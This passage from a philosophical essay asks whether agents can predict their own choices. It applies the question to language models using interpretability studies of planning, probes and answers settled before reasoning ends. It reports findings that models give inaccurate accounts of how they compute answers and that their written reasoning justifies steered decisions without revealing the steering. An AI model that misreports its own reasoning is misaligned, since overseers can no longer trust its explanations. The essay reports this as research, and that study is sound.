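The difference matters most when an agent meets others like itself. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks its opponent will act as it does with probability 0.9 values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so it cooperates, as it would at any probability above 0.75. An agent that treats the opponent's action as independent of its own always expects 1 point more from defecting.

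Here the agent's present action is evidence about someone else's action, but the calculation again needs only probabilities conditional on each option. Meulemans and colleagues say that the best response "ignores the self-model". They replace the self-model with whichever policy they are evaluating, for the present action and all later ones. In this respect, their ideal agent plans as AIXI does.

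They also describe agents that use the self-model. A one-step planner, like Self-AIXI, chooses the best present action and forecasts everything after it. A *k*-step planner assumes that it will choose the best action for *k* steps, counting the present one, and forecasts the rest. With *k* = 1, Ruth compares 6 with the alarm to 2 without it, and sets it. With *k* = 2, she assumes that she will run either way, compares 9 with the alarm to 10 without it, and leaves it off. The agent carries out only the first action and then calculates again, so with either value of *k*, Ruth chooses only about the alarm tonight and the run is a later choice. The value of *k* determines only whether she predicts the run by assuming that she will choose well or by consulting her record.

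Meulemans and colleagues add one condition about their ideal agent's present actions, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". The mixture must give every possible history, and so every available action, a probability above zero. Otherwise the agent would have to divide by zero to work out what would follow from an action it was certain not to take. When the agent has at least two actions to choose from, this condition is the weak thesis in mathematical form. The strong thesis has no counterpart in the model, since the agent assigns a probability to each option at every step.

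Meulemans and colleagues base their account of how agents that predict their own actions settle into stable behaviour partly on Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is probabilistically related to the other's. Spohn is an unexpected source, because he bans agents from assigning probabilities to the choices they are deliberating about. He explains that the players' acts may seem to cause each other when they really have a common cause, and that an agent's decision situation causes its act. Two copies of a program fit this description well. Each can take its own choice as a sign of the other's without having any view on how likely it is to make that choice, so Spohn can use probabilities that link the two choices and still keep his ban.

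The small amount of uncertainty prevents division by zero but leaves a related problem. If the agent's universe is among those in the mixture, its self-model becomes more accurate over time. An agent that always takes the best action therefore comes to give that action a probability close to 1 and its other options probabilities close to 0. Wyeth considers a similar agent that reads its own source code, and says it is an open problem what happens when the probabilities of some actions get very close to zero. For example, if Ruth has a fever in nearly all the remaining universes where she leaves the alarm off, she will value leaving it off as if it meant an evening with a fever, and may reject a good option for that reason.

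### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons with proofs can make this kind of mistake in its purest form. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem in their work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". It then takes the note with the higher payoff in the statement it proved.

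The agent should find the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $10." But it can prove the false-looking statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof and that the agent finds it before any other. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
2. *S* is then true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5. It doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
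3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent can establish this itself, because it knows its own program.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a sufficiently strong system of arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.

So *S* has a proof, and an agent will take the $5 if it finds that proof first. It never finds out that it was wrong, because it never takes the $10. Whether this happens depends on the order in which the agent searches. A sensible order might reach the correct statement first, but this isn't guaranteed.

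Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself avoid this problem. Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that holds for agents with limited memory and speed.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the problem to a simpler rule: if the agent can prove that it will do some disastrous thing, it does that thing, and otherwise it has coffee. Since such a proof would lead the agent to act, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, and the agent does the disastrous thing. The fault is easy to see in this rule, because a proof that one will do something is not a good reason to do it.

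The five-and-ten problem concerns the agent's present action. A proof about what the agent will do tomorrow doesn't create the same circle, because the agent won't settle tomorrow's action by acting on today's proof. The problem is therefore some of the best support for Levi and Spohn, but it supports a ban on using predictions of one's present act, not a ban on having them. A participant in the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* similarly distinguishes what an agent proves about its action from what it does. In *pitfalls with proofs*, too, the vulnerable agent is the one that would obey a proof that it will take a certain action.

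The best-known remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take the $5 takes the $10 instead. If *S* had a proof, the agent could also prove that it would take the $5, so it would take the $10 and get $10. That would make *S* false, so the second step of the argument fails. As long as its system of proof is consistent, an agent with this rule never proves which note it will take. Both options therefore remain serious possibilities for it, as Levi's weak thesis requires. However, the rule doesn't explain what makes a statement about the untaken option correct, and *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* discusses such a case, in which an agent takes the $5 and imagines taking the $10.

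*A simple approach to 5-and-10* tries to get the same ignorance without a special rule. Its agent looks for a function that gives the payoff of each action. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the agent can't prove that its search will fail, so it can't prove what it will do. A commenter objects that the problem comes back if the agent stops at the first function it finds, and adds that nobody knows whether it comes back if the agent checks all proofs up to some length. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent count its decisions and reason about what a similar agent would do in its place. The agent would then be predicting another agent's act, which Levi would allow. But if the other agent is similar enough for its choice to be informative, the first agent is in the absent-minded driver's position, and predicting the other means predicting itself.

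### A forecast that the agent can defy

The chicken rule makes an agent do the opposite of what it has proved it will do. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, asks what such defiance implies for prediction in general. In the paper's example, researchers have a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next. Bob is a rebel who doesn't do something if he is told he is at least 50% likely to do it, and does it if he is told a lower figure. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then use it to predict whether he will do something after seeing the prediction. If the prediction is 80%, he won't do it, and if it is 30%, he will.

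Askell concludes that deliberation *limits* prediction. If an agent is free to choose, we can't always predict what it will do, even if we know everything about it and it never decides at random. This conclusion is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows accurate predictions in most cases. But it also applies to predictions by other people, which Levi and Spohn never meant to rule out.

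The argument rests on three assumptions that can't all be true: that some process predicts every process accurately, that some process always does the opposite of the prediction it is given, and that the second can take the first's output as its input. People give up different assumptions for different puzzles. They respond to the halting problem in computer science by denying that a perfect predictor exists, and to the story of the time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather by denying that he can defy the prediction. In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to give up perfect prediction, and isn't very troubled by this, since the prediction affects what it predicts.

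Joyce holds that an agent's probabilities for its own acts "wash out" of its expected utilities and so give it no reason to act. Askell replies that Bob enjoys defying predictions, and that it isn't a fallacy for him to take them into account. That seems right, and it also limits Spohn's argument. Ruth can ignore her credence that she will set the alarm only because nothing she cares about depends on it. Bob's predictions of himself would matter to him, and he couldn't settle on one, just as the man in Damascus couldn't settle on a city.

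Askell's result applies to both present and later actions. Suppose Ruth is a rebel too, and on Monday night she predicts that she will run on Tuesday. If she remembers this at six, she stays in bed. If she has forgotten it, as she forgot the bet, the prediction can be accurate. The result depends on whether the prediction is available to the agent when it acts, not on how far ahead the act is. The agent doesn't have to deliberate either. If a lamp is wired to switch off whenever a computer predicts that it will be on, that prediction will also be false.

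Random choice would avoid the contradiction, but Askell's conditions exclude it. If Bob did the thing with probability 1 − *p* whenever he heard the figure *p*, the machine could correctly answer 50%. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way. If a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to do something, and then does the opposite of what the answer indicates, the oracle returns "yes" half of the time and "no" the other half. The program is then exactly 50% likely to do it. This randomization lets Wyeth and colleagues give an agent consistent beliefs about its own policy. Their agent sometimes has to choose at random, and then even a perfect self-model can give it only the probabilities of its choices.

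## Language models that choose one token at a time

A language model also leaves its next move partly to chance, but unlike Wyeth's agent it has no separate model of itself. Suppose someone asks one whether to take the train to the coast. The network receives the question as a row of tokens. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer, using the hidden states of the tokens before it. From the last hidden state in the row, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

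P(token) = exp(score / *T*) / (sum of exp(score / *T*) over all tokens)

Whoever runs the model can set its temperature, *T*. Suppose at *T* = 1, the reply begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. Halving *T* squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so "Yes" gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1.

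A sampling program draws one token and adds it to the end of the text. The network then processes the longer text and computes new probabilities. These steps repeat until the program draws a token that marks the end. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model can therefore do more computation on a hard question only by producing more tokens.

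### Whether the 0.6 is a prediction

The case for calling the 0.6 a prediction rests on how developers train the network. In the first phase, the network processes text written by people, and the training procedure raises the probability of each token that came next. If six in ten people answer such a question with "Yes", a well-trained network should give "Yes" a probability of about 0.6. The number is then a forecast of someone else's words. When the model writes the reply itself, the number also matches its own behavior, since at temperature 1 about 60% of its replies begin with "Yes".

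But any other number would have matched too, because the program uses that number to draw the token. If someone had changed the 0.6 to 0.1 just before the draw, 10% of the replies would have begun with "Yes". At temperature 0, every reply begins with "Yes", so 0.6 is a poor forecast of what the model does, even if it is still a good forecast of what people write.

Alternatively, the 0.6 could be part of a randomised act, like the absent-minded driver's roll of a die. Developers usually then train a model with rewards, which raises the probability of tokens in replies that scored well, whether or not a person would have written them. This makes the network a policy, and its option is then a lottery that gives "Yes" with probability 0.6, rather than "Yes" itself. Levi's test supports this reading, because the network's output guarantees the lottery but not "Yes". Someone who decides by tossing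 a coin can likewise be 50% confident of heads without predicting her own decision to toss it. But the network may never have compared this lottery with any other. The training procedure selected among probabilities, but it did so from outside the network and before anyone asked about the train.

The 0.6 might also be neither a prediction nor an act. A bent coin can land heads 60% of the time without predicting or choosing anything, and the same may be true of a network connected to a sampling program, at least for a single token.

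One way to choose among these readings is to look at how training corrects the number. The first phase of training corrects it when it doesn't match what someone wrote, as it should for a prediction about other people. Training with rewards corrects it when the result is bad, as it should for a policy. We would expect a credence in one's own options to be corrected when it misdescribes what the model itself will do, but neither phase does this. Unlike Self-AIXI's probability for its next action, a language model's 0.6 sets the odds of the draw and is never corrected for failing to predict it. So it is hard to treat the 0.6 as the kind of credence that the strong thesis forbids.

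### A forecast that gives away the first word

Suppose that the word "ticket" appears in 90% of the model's replies that begin with "Yes" and in 20% of its other replies. Before the first draw, the overall probability of "ticket" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Anyone who knows this probability and the two conditional ones can calculate the probability of "Yes", because (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6. If "Yes" is one of the model's present options, then under the strong thesis the model can assign the conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 but not the overall probability of 0.62, just as with Ruth's run.

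The network gives probabilities only for the next token, so it doesn't output the 0.62 probability that a reply mentions a ticket. A researcher can estimate that probability by running the model 1,000 times and counting the replies that mention one. About 600 replies will begin with "Yes", and about 540 of those will mention a ticket, as will about 80 of the other 400, for a total of about 620.

Treating the 0.6 as part of a randomised act doesn't remove the leak. If the model's option is a lottery that gives "Yes" with probability *p*, the overall probability of "ticket" is 0.2 + 0.7*p*, which is 0.62 when *p* = 0.6 and 0.83 when *p* = 0.9. An agent that knew the chance of "ticket" was 0.62 would therefore know which lottery it was about to choose, and even the weak thesis rules that out. If it only had a credence of 0.62 in "ticket", it would be committed to an expected value of 0.6 for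 *p*, but not to a particular lottery.

### What counts as one choice

So far we have treated the first token as the present choice and "ticket" as a later one. But a single token is a strange thing to count as a choice. People who use these models would more naturally say that the model chose to recommend the train.

By the test of control, a model can settle at most the next token at each step, and at temperature 0 it does. Spohn's test is whether later steps reopen anything, and often they don't. If "rabbit" takes two tokens and the model has written the first, the second may have a probability close to 1, and the next step only finishes the word. The first word of a reply leaves much more open. Between steps the model gains information about which token the program drew, although at temperature 0 the previous step had already fixed that. It loses almost no information, because the earlier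 hidden states are still available. The same network does the reasoning at every step, but on a different text each time, so the model can tell its steps apart, unlike the absent-minded driver, who can't tell his intersections apart. Two copies of a model that answer the same question at temperature 0 would be closer to his position.

A tool call is a better candidate for a single choice. It is a short piece of text, such as a function's name and the values to pass to it, that another program carries out once it is complete. Until then, its tokens have no effect outside the text. A model that reliably finishes the calls it begins can decide the whole call at the start, though not what the tool returns. The tokens after the function's name mostly carry out a decision already made, unless the model still has to work out the values. New information from outside arrives only with the tool's result,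 which the model then has to reason about. All four tests therefore put a boundary at roughly the end of the call, and what the model does with the result is a later choice.

A stretch of reasoning that ends in an answer is harder to classify. Many current models write out a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The model receives no new facts from outside while it reasons, but it may work something out, and a randomly sampled token may change the direction of its reasoning. If the answer is already fixed when the reasoning starts, the model can guarantee it, and a single choice covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning can still change the answer, then at the first token the answer is a later choice, and the reasoning that leads to it hasn't happened yet. Only experiments can determine which case applies to a particular model and question.

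### Rhymes that a model prepares in advance

The best-known evidence that a model can prepare a word several tokens ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

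To find out, they built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as a word or a rhyming sound. At the line break, before the second line had begun, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there in the original model, it became much more likely to end the line with "habit", and the earlier words changed so that they no longer set up a comparison with "like a". The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by injecting a feature for that word. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Of the positions they tried in the carrot poem, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

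Something in the model at the line break helps cause the seventh word of the next line. On Spohn's account, this looks like a decision the model makes early and then carries out. It is less clear that the word passes Levi's test, because an injected word failed to appear in 30% of cases. A word the model arrives at unaided may be more likely to appear, though. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed some features.

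Wu and colleagues had found much less preparation in older and smaller models. They distinguished two reasons why a hidden state might be useful for later tokens. The network may compute something now only because it will help later, which they call pre-caching, or whatever helps with the next token may happen to help with later ones too. They trained a version of GPT-2 so that errors at later positions could not influence what it learned to compute at earlier ones, which meant that training did not reward pre-caching. Its prediction error was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary GPT-2 and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. About 94% of the benefit of the earlier text therefore remained without pre-caching. In an artificial task designed to require advance computation, though, the ordinary network learned to pre-cache and the restricted one performed badly.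 Pre-caching also became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, a later model from Google. Features that mainly serve later positions contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that directly serve the next token. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generated text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path prepared further ahead.

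### Information that a model carries but may not use

A hidden state can contain information about a later word without helping to produce it. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple statistical model that they train to predict the later word from the hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen explain why a successful probe doesn't show planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). If a model only counted 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead without the model needing to plan.

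*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a language model can hold information about a coming rhyme and make almost no use of it. Ma and Rui trained probes on models from three families that were completing rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, the probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line took on the substituted rhyme in up to 63% of cases, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did. Those two models instead went back to the first line's rhyming word while they wrote the second line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with near zero is clear.

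In Rabinowicz's modular mind, one part likewise holds a forecast that the choosing part doesn't receive. At the line break, Qwen3-32B has something like a forecast of its later rhyme, and changing it makes almost no difference to what the model does. Gemma-3-27B has something closer to an intention, though the two can't be distinguished by probing alone.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to produce a particular later word and also causes it to produce earlier words that prepare for that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which suppressing the later word must change the tokens before it. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to take account of the noun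 that comes next. The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing the larger model's features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely.

Levi allows Ruth to reason from tonight's options to tomorrow's run. The model seems to go the other way, from "accountant" back to "an". Since "accountant" hardly ever follows "a", an outright forecast that "accountant" is coming would nearly settle the article, so the strong thesis would rule out that forecast while the model was still choosing the article. A defender could answer that the model is choosing "an accountant" as a single two-word option, not forecasting the noun. Hanna and Ameisen consider a related suggestion, that the model treats the phrase as one long word. They doubt it because models also plan when they write "there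 is 1 dog left", which is harder to read as one word. But a single decision can cover several words without making them one word, just as Spohn's plan for the next morning can cover several acts.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead such planning goes. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the last word of the second line took the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found preparation for the rhyme in all 23 models they tested, including some with only a billion parameters. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have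 been leading towards that rhyme. Their test may be more sensitive, because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, and its strong effect on the rhyme could hide a weaker effect of the words in between.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning ends

If a model settles its answer before thousands of tokens of reasoning, much more of what looks like deliberation would only carry out an earlier choice than when a model chooses a rhyme a few words ahead. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with tool calls. They trained probes to predict, before the first token of reasoning, whether a model would call a tool. They measured how often a probe scored a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one, where guessing would give 0.5. The result was above 0.9 for both of their main models on both sets of questions. The probe's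 reading before the reasoning agreed with its reading at the end more than 80% of the time.

They also pushed the hidden states towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions the models made after reasoning. In one case, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play music. Under the push, it decided in its reasoning to set the volume to 100, and it made the call. Its written reasoning often justified a reversed decision like this instead of resisting it.

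The experiment shows that this direction in the hidden states can change the decision, since pushing in an unrelated direction never did. It doesn't show that the decision was complete before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept pushing while the model reasoned. If someone whispered "call the tool" to a person throughout her deliberation, we couldn't conclude from her choice that she had made it at the start. The probe's success is also ambiguous, since the request and the list of tools may indicate which decision is likely, and an observer could use them to predict it even if the model hadn't decided anything yet.

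*Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that has to decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and compares probes of its hidden state with a forecast from the text alone. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and the text forecast 0.631, so the hidden state was hardly more predictive than the conversation. The probe's score rose sharply only at the end of the reasoning. When the model had to decide without reasoning first, a probe at the same position scored 0.997. The prompt ends at the same point in both cases, but by Spohn's test the intervention is a later choice when the model reasons first and a present choice when it doesn't.

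How early an answer becomes readable also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they used a probe to read off the likely answer, made the model answer at once, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning had reached a conclusion. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the written reasoning revealed a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in how the probe and the judge gained accuracy over the course of the reasoning was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was still 0.227 on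 GPQA-Diamond, so a difficult question doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning and the internal answer develop together.

They could also stop the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, which cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise tracks how the predicted answer changes during reasoning and counts the tokens generated after it settles. If stopping early leaves the answer unchanged, the remaining reasoning wasn't needed to reach it. The model might still have changed its answer if that reasoning had turned up a mistake, so by Spohn's demanding standard it may not have finished deciding.

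Probes can also mislead about when a model decides on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that reasoning usually names several candidate answers, and that just before the model names one, its hidden state has to contain what it needs to write that name. In a puzzle with one right answer, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, when guessing would give 18.6%. The final answer could be read only at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but 85.7% of the time one token before. An apparent early decision about the answer may therefore be information about the next word. The pattern did not hold in a test of another model, Qwen3-8B, with general-knowledge questions and a different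 kind of probe, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention.

### What a model reports about its own behaviour

A model can also say what it would do, but its answer needn't draw on the hidden states that would produce the behaviour. A model trained on many conversations about travel could have learned that assistants usually recommend the train and, for that reason alone, report that it would too.

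Binder and colleagues designed a test for this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model on facts about how it behaves in hypothetical situations, and trained a second, stronger model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on those facts, the second should have predicted the first's behaviour at least as well. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it had another source of information about itself. The researchers then trained it to behave differently, without telling it that its behaviour had changed, and its predictions changed to match.

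They tested predictions of what the model does at temperature 0 and of how its behaviour varies at temperature 1. For the train question, a correct prediction at temperature 0 is that the model will begin with "Yes", while at temperature 1 it is that 60% of its replies will. A model that predicts this variation well has knowledge of its own policy, but no amount of self-knowledge would let it predict a particular draw.

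The test also separates the prediction from the behaviour. If a model writes "I will recommend the train" and then answers in the same conversation, its forecast is part of the text it continues. If this raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.95, the forecast is more accurate mainly because the model made it. Researchers prevent this by asking for the forecast in one conversation and observing the behaviour in another. The separation does for predictions what forgetting did for Ruth's bet. It also makes the behaviour a later choice by any of the four tests, and Levi would not object to predicting it.

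More recent experiments give reasons to be cautious about what models report. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that roughly estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It was explaining a past calculation rather than predicting its behaviour, but the result shows that a model can do something reliably and still wrongly describe how it does it. Similarly, in the case of the reversed tool calls, the written reasoning did not include the fact that the researchers had pushed the decision. A model's correct forecast of its answer is therefore no evidence that it can explain what leads to that answer.

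### What would show that a model deliberates

The crowding-out thesis applies to a language model only if the model deliberates, which for Levi's and Spohn's purposes means comparing options by their consequences and acting on the result. To show that a model does this, an experimenter would have to find at least two options represented in it at the same time, along with something like a value for each. She would then have to change one of the values without changing the question, and see whether the choice changed accordingly.

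The rhyme experiment is partial evidence that the model deliberates. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and suppressing one made the model more likely to use the other. But the model may have chosen the word with the stronger association, as a familiar name comes to mind before an unfamiliar one, without comparing the lines that the words would lead to.

Written reasoning allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can read and alter any comparison it contains. Suppose the model writes that the train costs $40 and the bus $60, and then recommends the train. The experimenter could change the train fare in the reasoning to $90 and let the model continue from there. If it switched to the bus in most such cases, and didn't switch when she altered an irrelevant detail, the comparison would be affecting the choice. If it kept recommending the train and found new reasons for it, the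 written comparison would be a justification for a choice made in some other way. The findings of Boppana and colleagues suggest that models would do better on this test with hard questions than with easy ones. People also rationalise choices they have already made, so an occasional failure wouldn't show that a model never deliberates.

If a model doesn't deliberate, the thesis doesn't limit what it may predict. It can assign a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.62 to "ticket", just as Ruth's neighbour can predict her alarm. But then critics of Levi and Spohn couldn't cite language models as agents that assign probabilities to their present options, because a system that doesn't deliberate can't be a counterexample to a claim about deliberation.

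If a model deliberates only in its written reasoning, its options are the answers it is comparing, not individual tokens, and they stay open until it settles on one. The strong thesis allows a researcher to use a probe to predict the model's upcoming answer with 95% accuracy, because the researcher is making the forecast, not the model. The model would conflict with the thesis if it made such a forecast part of its own deliberation, for example by writing that it will probably recommend the train anyway and counting that as a reason to recommend it.
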